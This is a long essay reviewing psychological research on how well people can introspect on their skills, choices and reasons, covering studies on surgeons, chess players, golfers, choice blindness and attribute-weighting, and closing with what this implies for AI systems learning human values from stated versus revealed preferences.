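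A detailed question also gives experts a chance to work out an answer they did not already have. A surgeon might explain how to handle a tool by recalling a textbook or picturing what they would tell a student. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) used video clips of heart operations to prompt nine specialists, who reported 137 different mental processes. Such clips can correct a false memory of an operation, but they cannot show what anyone was thinking.

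It may not matter for teaching where experts' answers come from. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and trainee surgeons to ordinary lessons or to lessons based on the interviews. On a practice model, the group given the new lessons averaged 17.75 out of 19, and the other group averaged 15.14. One of the interviewed surgeons taught the new lessons and a different teacher taught the ordinary ones, so the lessons may not explain the whole difference. Recovering this knowledge also takes time. Sullivan and colleagues needed about 30 hours to analyse the colonoscopy.

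### Looking for a better move

Chess players can say what they are trying to do and still be wrong about how they are doing it. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong players a position with two winning sequences and asked for the shorter one. The shorter sequence took three moves. The more familiar one took five and ended in a smothered mate, in which a knight attacks a king trapped by its own pieces.

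All the players soon saw the smothered mate. They said they then looked for a shorter win, but none of them found the one available, which took three moves. An eye-tracking camera showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate. Another group of equally strong players saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and all of them found the three-move win.

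In the Einstellung effect, named after the German word for a mental set, a familiar idea keeps people from finding a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, propose that the familiar idea directs attention to whatever supports it, which makes it seem even better. Stronger chess players resisted the effect more often, but only half of the International Masters found the shorter win when a familiar one was available, whereas all of them found it when the familiar one was not.

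The players were probably right that they were looking for a shorter win, and nothing in their eye movements suggests otherwise. But they seem to have been unaware that their attention kept returning to the idea they were trying to get away from. The researchers did not ask them which squares they had been looking at, so we don't know whether they would have got that wrong too.

People can also look at a square for more than one reason. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 club players on positions where a familiar checkmate in one corner looked possible but did not work. In one position, the familiar move was reasonable but not the best. Eight players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at that corner. The nine experts who found better moves gradually looked elsewhere but glanced back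 at the corner more often, perhaps to check how their new move would affect the pieces there. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert avoided it.

These players' reports mostly agreed with their eye movements. Most said they had considered the familiar move first, and experts had looked at that corner within 0.4 seconds on average. Those who found better moves said they had ruled out the checkmate and then searched the rest of the board, which matched their eye movements. Sheridan and Reingold had helped them by showing the position again with the corner outlined. Some players may also have inferred the order of their thoughts from the position. Still, experts seem able to give a fair outline of how they reached a move, even if they do not notice everything that guides their search.

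### When attention gets in the way

If practised steps run without attention, paying attention to them might make performance worse. The sports psychologist Richard Masters proposed that attention breaks a practised movement back into the separate steps of a beginner. Each step then has to be started separately, which slows the movement and adds a chance of error at each transition between steps. Masters thought this happens under pressure, when anxious people fall back on the rules they learned.

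In a 1992 experiment, some beginners received written instructions for golf putting. Others practised without instructions while calling out random letters, which made it hard for them to work out rules of their own. Under pressure, the second group continued to improve and the first did not. However, the second group had stopped calling out letters by then, and this alone might have helped them.

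Beilock and colleagues tested how attention affects putting in 21 experienced golfers. In one condition, the golfers said "stop" at the exact moment they finished the swing. In another, they listened to a series of tones and said "tone" when they heard a particular one. On average, the ball stopped 19.4 cm from the target when they attended to the swing and 13.7 cm away when they listened to the tones. In practice putts, with no extra task, the average was 15.1 cm.

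Experienced footballers showed a similar pattern when they dribbled a ball round a slalom course. They did better with their stronger right foot when they were distracted, but better with their left foot when they paid attention to it, as novices did with either foot. The benefit of attention therefore seems to depend on how practised a particular movement is, not on general expertise.

Typing is an even clearer example. Logan and Crump (2009) had skilled typists type only the letters in a word that belonged to one hand. The typists made more errors and slowed down, even when every letter belonged to that hand and there was nothing to leave out. The disruption disappeared when colours marked the letters to type and the typists could ignore their hands. This fits Logan and Crump's proposal that one loop chooses the words and another moves the fingers, because the first has to slow the second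 down to monitor it.

People can get used to attending to their movements. In another experiment by Beilock and Carr, described in Scientific American, 54 beginners practised putting in one of three ways. One group practised normally, one practised while doing a distracting task, and one practised in front of a camera, believing that a professional would criticise them. Only the camera group avoided getting worse under pressure.

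Arsal and colleagues point out that in the experiments where attention did harm, the experimenter usually chose what people attended to. Few golfers normally monitor the moment their club stops. When Toner and Moran let expert golfers choose a flaw in their own technique and correct it, their putting did not suffer. *The Psychologist* describes a study in which golfers under pressure putted best while thinking of a single word that summed up the whole action. Attention to a detail that someone else picked may therefore do more harm than attention in general.

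None of these experiments measured what people could report. Attention could make a skill easier to describe while making the performance worse. For example, a typist who concentrates on her left hand may type badly but find out where her fingers go, although she would then be describing a disrupted version of her normal typing.

### Do experts think about what they are doing?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the classic account further. In his view, beginners apply rules to decide what to do, while experts simply see what the situation requires and respond. He compared rules to training wheels, which a rider has to remove to become skilled. If he was right, an expert who recites rules is describing how they learned the skill, or how they teach it.

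Barbara Montero, a philosopher and former ballet dancer, argues that experts often think about their movements without performing any worse. She recommends that athletes practise in ways that keep their movements from becoming so automatic that attention disrupts them. According to Arsal and colleagues, experts might want this because they are still trying to improve, and they have to notice a fault to correct it. Most drivers stop trying to improve once they can get to work safely, so they lose nothing by letting their driving become automatic.

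The philosophers Wayne Christensen and John Sutton and the psychologist Doris McIlwain argue that thought contributes to almost all skilled action, but in different amounts at different levels. Drivers can leave most of their braking to habit because it works in much the same way on every journey, but they have to think ahead about traffic because it keeps changing. *Embodied Learning in Physical Activity* cites the three researchers' study of an expert mountain biker and gives the rider's way of looking ahead and adjusting to the trail as an example of a mental skill. *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* adds that skilled people often have to construct a solution to a problem rather than retrieve one they have used before.

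In *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking*, Christensen, Sutton and McIlwain suggest that experts sometimes fail under pressure for reasons other than distraction or thinking too much about themselves. If so, a missed putt in a final is not good evidence that the golfer would have done better by thinking less.

The experiments fit this view better than they fit Dreyfus's, as long as we separate an expert's aims and strategy from their fine control. A golfer aims to hole the ball, and their strategy includes choosing its speed and line. Fine control covers the exact timing and force of the swing. Experts report their aims well in all these studies. They can also report much of their strategy, though they leave out many decisions unless someone asks, and the chess players did not notice how a familiar idea was limiting their search. They report much less about fine control, and even surgeons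 who say what to do often do not say how to do it. Paying attention to fine control is also what most clearly disrupts practised movements.

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), the philosopher Jason Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer defend a different claim, that skill depends on knowing facts. They start by observing that skilled people can make mistakes on purpose. A clown can trip when he chooses to, because he controls his tripping. They argue that this kind of control requires knowing what to do to start the action, which is knowledge of a fact. An archer, for example, knows that she can begin a shot by fitting an arrow to the bow. As people improve, they learn more such facts and get better at choosing what to do.

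The best-known evidence against the view that skill needs knowledge of facts comes from H.M., a man who could form hardly any new memories of events after brain surgery. Over three days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although each day he had no memory of having done it before. Many researchers concluded that skill does not need such knowledge. Stanley and Krakauer reply that someone explained the task to H.M. every day. They cite a later study in which patients with amnesia learned to use unfamiliar tools. These patients improved their movements from day to day but could not begin without fresh instructions.

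Stanley and Krakauer therefore divide skill into knowledge and what they call motor acuity, the precision and smoothness that come with practice. They accept that acuity may not require knowledge of facts. In *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, Toner (2014) supports their view and thinks athletes need such knowledge to maintain and improve their skills. In *Knowledge and skill*, van Dijk and Bongers (2013) object that the argument still treats knowledge and skill as separate kinds of thing.

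The argument about H.M. is convincing, but many beginners also know how to start a task, so the argument does not show how much of the difference between an expert and a beginner is knowledge of facts.

Even if skill involves knowing facts, experts may be unable to explain what they know. Stanley and Krakauer describe a boxer who fights left-handers very well but cannot say anything informative about how he does it. He can throw some punches and say "this is how you fight a southpaw", and they count this as knowledge of a fact. Dreyfus would also expect the boxer to describe his skill poorly, and would disagree only about whether he knows something he cannot describe.

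## How well people know why they chose

People often have little to say about how they type or balance a bicycle, but they usually have an answer ready when asked why they took a job or enjoyed a party. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that these answers seldom come from introspection. They thought people explain their own behaviour with theories about cause and effect, most of which they share with everyone around them.

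On one view, people explain their own reactions correctly when the real cause is one that most people would think of, and wrongly otherwise. A stranger who knew the circumstances should therefore do about equally well. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may remember nothing about how his enjoyment came about. He may instead have asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, thought of a sensible answer, and checked that nobody he strongly disliked had been there.

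### Stockings, detergent and a disliked teacher

Nisbett and Wilson supported this with a series of small studies. In one, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

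In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named the first example they could think of in various categories. Some of the pairs were meant to bring a particular answer to mind. Students who had memorised "ocean–moon", for instance, were expected to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The eight pairs of this kind doubled the average frequency of the intended answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably influenced their answers.

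In a third study, people watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being cold and distrustful of his students. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found the same features irritating. The second group wrongly denied that disliking the teacher had affected how they rated these features, and thought instead that the features had made them dislike him.

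Nisbett and Nancy Bellows then tested whether people explained their own judgements any better than outsiders could. Women read a long job application in which the experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women made four judgements about the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced each one. Observers read only a one-line description of each fact and guessed what its influence would be.

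| Judgement of the applicant | Correlation between women's reports and the true effects | Correlation between women's reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How likeable she was | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The women were right about what influenced their judgements of intelligence, where most people know what ought to count, but so were the observers (0.98). For the other three judgements, the women's reports had little or no relation to the true effects, and the observers made much the same mistakes. We would expect this if both groups relied on the same theories. However, each correlation compares only five averages, one for each fact, so the low ones are very imprecise. The averages could also hide some women who knew what had influenced them.

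Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but added that they had been no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They also accepted that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) takes this criticism further and argues that the studies cannot rule out that people gave the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

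### Who was influenced?

A difference between two groups does not show which individuals were affected. Suppose eight of 40 students who had memorised "ocean–moon" named Tide when asked for a detergent, compared with four of 40 who had not seen the pair. The pair probably accounts for four of the eight answers, but nobody can tell which four. A student who says "my mother uses Tide" could be one of the other four, and could be right about why he chose it. Even a student influenced by the pair might not have thought of Tide if his mother had used another brand, so his explanation could be correct but incomplete.

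Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, raised a different problem. People who saw the cold teacher never saw the warm one, so they could not observe how his manner affected their opinion of his accent. They had to imagine what they would have thought if he had been friendly. Even perfect introspection could not have given them the answer, because they had never made the comparison. The same is true of the shoppers, who each saw the stockings in only one arrangement.

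This is a good reason not to treat the studies as a test of introspection. But the viewers said with some assurance that the accent had put them off the teacher, so they were at least overconfident about a question they could not answer by introspection.

An older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier is harder to explain as a problem of comparing groups. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Most said the idea had just come to them. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord. Before moving the cord,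 Maier showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew to be useless. All of them said this was the hint that had helped.

### When thinking aloud can be trusted

Ericsson and Simon thought people could accurately report information they were attending to, either while it was in short-term memory or immediately afterwards, so psychologists could rely on these reports. If asked about anything else, people would have to work out an answer, and might get it wrong.

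A woman multiplying 17 by 6 in her head might say "sixty, forty-two, a hundred and two". Each number is already in her mind, so saying it aloud hardly changes what she does. If she were thinking in pictures, she would also have to translate them into words. If an experimenter asked why she had started with the tens, she might have to invent a reason because she had never thought about it, and doing so could change how she tackled the next problem.

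By the same rule, questions about a particular occasion are preferable. People can answer "What were you thinking just before you answered?" from memory, but they may answer "How did you do these problems?" with a general theory. Some thoughts still go unreported, because people tend to stop talking when a task becomes difficult. Practised steps may never reach short-term memory, which could be why the golfers who thought aloud said so little about their swing.

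One well-known experiment seemed to contradict the rule. Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were using. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated a correct rule, or one closely related to it, on only 48.4% of trials. They seemed to know more than they could say. But people who did not know the rule still had an even chance of choosing the right pile. If k is the proportion of trials on which they knew the answer, then

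k + ½(1 − k) = 0.718,

which makes k about 0.44. People therefore stated the rule about as often as they knew the answer. When Dulany and O'Connell repeated the experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

These people were deliberately trying out rules, which is probably the easiest kind of thinking to report. A shopper thinking aloud might accurately report the thought "this pair feels softer", but she would still not know that it felt softer because she had picked it up last.

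The disagreement is therefore narrower than it first seems. Nisbett and Wilson denied only that people have access to their mental processes. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that this still allows people access to their sensations, feelings and plans, which are the things Ericsson and Simon's own theory says people can report. Neither side thought that people could simply observe one thought causing another.

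### Defending a choice one did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

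People noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including people who said in a later interview that they had noticed something raised the total to no more than 26%. People did no better when the two faces were very different. They noticed more when they had unlimited time to choose, but still spotted no more than 27% immediately. The researchers called this choice blindness, and the same group later used a similar trick to make people think they had said a word they had not.

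Some people defended their supposed choice by mentioning features that only the second face had. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman, for example, might say they had picked her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only the first face, such as saying they had chosen a solemn woman because she smiled. These people seem to have remembered something of their original choice. Independent raters found that explanations given after a switch were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of choices people had really made.

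Johansson and colleagues raised the possibility that people also make up the reasons for their real choices. The similarity between the two sets of explanations does not establish this, because true and invented explanations can sound alike. The trick also misled people about what they had chosen. Someone who believes she is holding the photograph she picked will naturally look at it for reasons, even if she had known her real reasons a few seconds earlier.

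Choice blindness occurs with food and drink as well as photographs. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), shoppers at a tasting stall chose between two jams or two teas, which the researchers then secretly switched. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. But the rate depends heavily on the experiment. In *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014), people making evaluative choices between faces missed only 27% of the switches at the time, and 21% when asked later.

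### Noticing and saying nothing

Some people may notice a switch but keep quiet. They may not want to accuse the experimenter of cheating, or they may assume they pointed at the wrong photograph. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* reports three experiments in which people mentioned more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable, perhaps because a mix-up then seemed more likely and less awkward to point out.

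Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, examined people's pupils, which widen with surprise, for signs that they had noticed a switch without reporting it. In two experiments with a total of 64 people, participants chose between pictures on a computer. On eight of 30 trials, the computer showed them the picture they had rejected instead of the one they had chosen, and left it on the screen for five seconds before they explained their choice. Their pupils widened after a switch whether or not they said anything about it. The researchers also questioned participants afterwards and found that they had often noticed a switch without mentioning it.

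Grassi and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence that people detect switches without reporting them. Pupil responses alone cannot prove this, because the brain can register a mismatch that the person does not notice, as when typists slowed down after errors they denied making. What people said afterwards is more direct evidence, although some may have been reluctant to admit that the trick had fooled them. The computer task also gave people longer to look and involved no sleight of hand, so we cannot infer from it how many of the original participants noticed.

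Whether people noticed the swap also affects how to interpret their explanations. Someone who believes she chose the photograph she is shown, and says she liked the dark hair, is confabulating. If she knows it is the wrong photograph and says the same thing to be polite, her answer is not evidence about introspection.

### An interview before seeing the picture

People can be much better at spotting the switch when they are questioned differently. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with similar photographs, again switching three of the 15. After two of the switches, they showed people the photograph and asked why they had chosen it, as in the original experiment. After the third, they put the photograph face down and interviewed the person about the choice before letting them look.

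The interviewer encouraged the person to go back to the moment of choosing and recall what they had been seeing, hearing and feeling, rather than asking for reasons. Whenever the person began to justify the choice or talk in general terms, the interviewer steered them back to that moment. The interviewer also watched for signs that the person was really remembering, such as slower speech, an unfocused gaze and concrete details. People noticed 80% of the switches after these interviews, but missed most of them without an interview, much as in the original experiment.

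Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but can become aware of it with expert help. The result supports the first claim better than the second. A long interview about a face also helps a person remember the face, and that would be enough to notice a switch. The photograph lay face down during the interview, so people could recall the first face without seeing a second one that might suggest different reasons. To know whether the interviews also recovered the true reasons for the choice, researchers would need an independent measure of those reasons.

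### Do people interpret themselves?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in the National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* (2011) that people know their own thoughts in much the same way as they know other people's, by interpretation. They have more evidence about themselves, since they can hear their own inner speech and see their own mental images. Most people, and many philosophers, assume instead that we interpret behaviour to learn about other minds but know our own without any interpretation, as Peters (2013) notes in *Interpretive sensory-access theory and conscious intentions*.

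Suppose a woman decides to leave a party. On the ordinary view, she knows about the decision directly. According to Carruthers, she may hear herself say "time to go" in her head, notice that she is looking for her coat, and conclude that she has decided to leave. She makes this inference too quickly to notice it. A friend who sees her looking for her coat can reach the same conclusion, but cannot hear the words in her head.

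Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, set out four ways in which people might know why they made a decision:

1. They might perceive one thought causing another, as they seem to see one billiard ball make another move.
2. They might know which reason they acted on because they chose to act on it.
3. They might know what they were thinking and feeling, and infer which of these things caused the decision.
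4. They might have to infer even what they were thinking.

They attribute the third view to Nisbett and Wilson and the fourth to Carruthers. The first view seems unlikely even to people who trust introspection, because decisions do not usually feel forced by a thought. Nisbett and Lee Ross later wrote that nobody can observe a mental process, because nobody can observe causes. Kozuch and Nichols reply that this claim, if true, needs no experiments to support it. Experiments are more useful for finding out whether people can say which reason they acted on, however they come to know it.

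Kozuch and Nichols also tested the common claim that people are surprised to learn how little they can introspect. Carruthers had suggested asking whether a woman called Mary could be deciding to fetch water without knowing it. In unpublished pilot work, the Shuar of the Ecuadorian Amazon said this was impossible, though they agreed that someone else might not know what she was deciding. In Kozuch and Nichols's own five experiments, people did not think they had access to everything in their minds, but the researchers concluded that people still overestimate their access, especially to their decisions. This conclusion depends on how much access people really have, and when researchers measured this more carefully for one kind of decision, people did better than most experts expected.

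### A hundred choices between homes

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each person make 100 choices, enough for the researchers to work out what had guided that person. People chose between imaginary homes to rent in two experiments and between real films in a third. Each experiment had about 240 people after exclusions. Each choice was between two options described in a table of nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the amount of traffic nearby. People had to wait seven seconds before each choice. After making their film choices, they had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked.

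The researchers assumed that each person gave every attribute a weight, which is how much it counted in their choices. In the standard model, a person adds up the weighted attributes of each option and chooses the option with the higher total:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where x is how well the option scores on an attribute and w is the weight of that attribute. People often simplify the sum. They may consider only one attribute, count every attribute they care about equally, or note which option is better on each attribute and ignore by how much.

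The method matters because people with the same priorities can make different choices. Suppose size has a weight of 0.75, the kitchen has a weight of 0.20, and nothing else counts. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0 for its kitchen, and Home B scores 0.3 for size and 1 for its kitchen. (The scores are only for illustration.)

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh both attributes fully | 0.375 | 0.425 | B |
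| Consider size alone | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
| Count both attributes equally | 0.5 | 1.3 | B |
| Keep the weights, but note only which home is better on each attribute | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

A computer found the weights and decision method that best fitted each person's 100 choices. Only 40% of people weighed every factor fully. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they may have counted some people's accurate reports of how they chose as mistakes.

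After making their choices, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of the three shortcuts and said whether they had used them. For each person, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine weights that person reported and the nine that fitted their choices.

| Result | Homes, first experiment | Homes, second experiment | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
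| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average for each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

On a scale from −1 to 1, the weights people reported were wrong by an average of 0.13 and 0.12 for homes and 0.21 for films.

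Participants were less accurate about their method. They were right more often than the roughly 17% expected from guessing, but more than half were wrong about at least one shortcut. Many therefore knew what they cared about but could not say exactly how they had used it to choose.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they expected a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior academics gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. But the experts were almost exactly right in predicting that 36% of people would describe the method correctly.

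### Choosers against paid observers

Some of this accuracy could come from common knowledge. Anyone can guess that renters will prefer less traffic, and people could also have noticed that they kept choosing the bigger home. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested checking for this in earlier studies of attribute weights by comparing people's reports about themselves with their beliefs about other people.

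Morris and colleagues therefore recruited more than 400 observers. Each saw all 100 choices made by one person and tried to report that person's weights and method. They had far more information than the observers in the Nisbett and Bellows study, who read only one-line descriptions. Morris and colleagues also paid their observers, but not the choosers, more for accurate reports.

The choosers still did better than the observers. For homes, the choosers' reported weights had an average correlation of 0.80 with the fitted weights, compared with about 0.63 for the observers. For films, the correlations were about 0.57 and 0.32. Choosers were also more likely to name the whole method correctly, though this difference was smaller and the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

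This contradicts the prediction that people explain their own choices no better than outsiders do. But Nisbett and Wilson allowed for exceptions, because people sometimes know things about themselves that others don't. A woman who has lived in a cramped flat may know that she hates small homes, and could report giving size a high weight without introspecting on the choices she has just made.

Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. People who said they had more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, although they should have known more about their own tastes. Observers demographically similar to the person they were judging did no better than other observers. The second comparison is weak, because two people of the same age and background can want very different homes. Using partners or close friends as observers would have been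 a better test.

The choosers' advantage doesn't refute Carruthers either. Someone who repeatedly says "too small" in her head has evidence that no observer can see, and she could use it to infer how much she cared about size. Direct access and self-interpretation both predict that she will do better than the observer. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need to test whether choosers are still more accurate than observers when they have had no inner speech, images or feelings to interpret, and nobody has found an easy way to create those conditions.

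Accuracy also varied enormously between people, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Some of this variation must be noise, because there were only nine attributes per person. People who reported more insight into themselves on questionnaires were no more accurate than others.

### How far the result extends

The task made people's choices unusually easy to report. It listed every attribute by name, whereas someone viewing a real flat may respond to the smell of the hallway without putting it into words. People were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to explain it later. Around half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, and someone who has decided to take the bigger home every time only has to remember that decision. The correlations remained high when these people were excluded, so their answers do not account for the result,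 but the task may have encouraged others to adopt simple rules as well.

The fitted weights are also estimates. The model assumed that people used the same weights and method throughout, and that one attribute did not change the importance of another. If these assumptions were wrong, some people may have been more accurate than they appeared. People might also use different weights when spending real money on a home.

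These results are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues asked only about the nine attributes in the table, not about influences such as whether an option appeared on the left or the right. A person could know precisely how much she cared about the kitchen without knowing that she favoured the home on the right. To cover both kinds of influence, Morris and colleagues suggest using a subtle visual cue to change how people choose and seeing whether they can report the change.

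A student thesis on food seems to give the opposite result. Farber (2026), in *What You Bring to the Table*, had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% of them, about 61 people, ranked first the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices. Guessing would have produced about 52 matches.

People may well know less about how they choose food than about how they choose homes. Someone might believe they put health first but keep picking whatever tastes best. But 27 choices are very few for estimating the importance of nine attributes. Morris and colleagues used 100 because simulations they ran before their experiments showed that they needed a large number. If Farber's estimates often identified the wrong attribute, even people who knew their own priorities perfectly would have seemed to get them wrong.

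Farber also could not identify any systematic strategy in 53.8% of the participants. If they had none, there may have been no single most important attribute for them to name, and any answer would have been scored as wrong. Alternatively, 27 choices may have been too few to reveal their strategies, in which case the low match is only weak evidence about what they knew.

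## Whether hidden mechanisms make stated goals unreliable for value learning

Value learning means inferring what people want from their words and behaviour so that an AI system can act on it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) describe a traveller who tells an AI assistant to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The assistant might book a ticket with a very long stopover, which the traveller did not want but never thought to rule out. His earlier bookings might have shown that he always pays more to avoid long waits.

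Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. AI developers use both. They write instructions and principles for a model to follow. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people choose between pairs of the model's answers and developers train it to give the kind of answer people choose. According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), statements tend to reflect people's ideals and what they think others will approve of, while choices also depend on the circumstances and trade-offs people face.

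### The case for distrusting stated goals

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *The limits of introspection*, a 2011 essay on the forum LessWrong, that people know their own goals much less directly than they think. He relied mainly on the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. His argument, with its consequence for value learning added as a fourth step, runs as follows:

1. People cannot observe the mental processes that produce their behaviour.
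2. When they explain what they did, they pick the most plausible reason, and do no better than an outsider would.
3. They work out their own goals in the same way as they work out other people's.
4. A stated goal is therefore a guess, and an AI system that relies on it learns little that an observer could not have guessed.

In one of Alexander's examples, Nisbett and Schachter gave people electric shocks to see how much they could stand. Half had taken a dummy pill that they were told caused palpitations and tremors, which shocks also cause. These people tolerated shocks four times as strong as the other half did, apparently because they blamed the pill for how they felt. But only three of the twelve the experimenters questioned made any connection with the pill. One of the other nine said he was used to electricity because he had played with radios as a child.

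A reader of the essay objected that the pill may have affected only those three. That seems unlikely, because three people out of twelve could raise the average fourfold by themselves only if they tolerated about 13 times as much as everyone else. Some of the people who denied being influenced were probably wrong about why they could bear the shocks, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they were wrong about what they were trying to do.

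### From mechanism to goal

There is good evidence that the mechanisms of vision, speech and movement are hidden from introspection, but this alone does not show that people's stated goals are unreliable. Most of the ball players who misdescribed their gaze were surely right that they wanted to catch the ball. An observer can check this by watching how their movements change to serve that goal. A catcher runs left if the wind carries the ball left, and stops if someone else catches it. Similarly, people whose cursor drifted off target during motor adaptation did not know why, but they knew which target they were supposed to hit.

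These cases are easy because the goals were simple, the test came within seconds, and the experimenter had often set the goal. Any spectator could have said that a catcher wants the ball, so the catcher's report, though accurate, is not good evidence of introspection.

Goals further removed from the action are harder to check. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and abstract values such as security. A man out jogging knows he is heading for the park, and probably knows he wants to get fit. He could more easily be wrong about whether he cares more about his health or about impressing his neighbours. The evidence from catching does not help with that question.

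The second step is too general. Outsiders did as well as participants in the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson chose, but in the study by Morris and colleagues, people choosing homes described their own priorities better than observers who had seen every choice.

The third step could be true without making stated goals worthless. A doctor infers an infection from a fever and a blood test, and patients sensibly act on the diagnosis. How much to trust an inference depends on the evidence for it, and people have evidence about themselves that nobody else has.

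### Learning one's own values

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on making AI systems act as people want, think people learn about their own values much as they learn about anything else. Someone might say, "I thought I wanted to be a manager, but I hated it." This makes sense only if she had a belief about her values that could be wrong. On this account, feelings such as pleasure and disgust are the evidence people use to learn what they value.

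Suppose a woman tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them and concludes that she likes them. When she learns that they are ant larvae, she feels disgusted and changes her mind. Later she reflects that the thought of any insect in her mouth would disgust her, so her disgust is weak evidence about whether this dish is worth eating, and she partly changes her mind back. In the same way, a wet pavement is weaker evidence of rain once we know that someone left a sprinkler on.

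Wentworth and Lorell therefore accept something close to the sceptic's third step but not the conclusion. If they are right, a stated goal can rest on good or bad evidence, and when someone says she wants to be a nurse, we should trust her more if she has ten years' experience as a nurse than if she has just left school.

Critics reply that someone who tries a new food and dislikes it has learned about the food, not about herself. An adult who has given up a teenage ideal may have changed her values rather than discovered what they were all along. Two people could also agree on all the facts about a feeling but disagree about whether it reveals a value or interferes with one.

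Wentworth and Lorell say that people reason as though they had values to discover, but leave open whether such values exist. Alexander doubted that they do. In a comment below his essay, he said that someone who always eats dinner at six has a tendency we can describe as a preference, but a stable preference need not be causing it. If he is right, a stated goal cannot be an accurate report of a goal stored in the mind. The stated goal could still help predict what the person will do and what they will later be glad to have done, which is much of what an AI assistant needs to know.

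### Stronger reasons for doubt

A sceptic can make a stronger case from mistakes about motives and likings than from mistakes about mechanisms. In an experiment by Zimbardo and colleagues that Alexander describes, either a friendly or a rude researcher asked people to eat an insect. Everyone ate it, but only those who had met the rude researcher said they liked it. The usual explanation is that people who met the friendly researcher could tell themselves they had done it to please someone nice, while those who met the rude one had no such excuse and decided that they must have wanted to.

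This is more worrying for value learning than a mistake about gaze angles, because an AI system that believed what these people said would serve them more insects. People also misreport what keeps them from acting on their values. Latané and Darley found that bystanders are less likely to help when other people are present, but those who had not helped did not mention the others when asked why. In choice blindness experiments, people defended choices they had not made.

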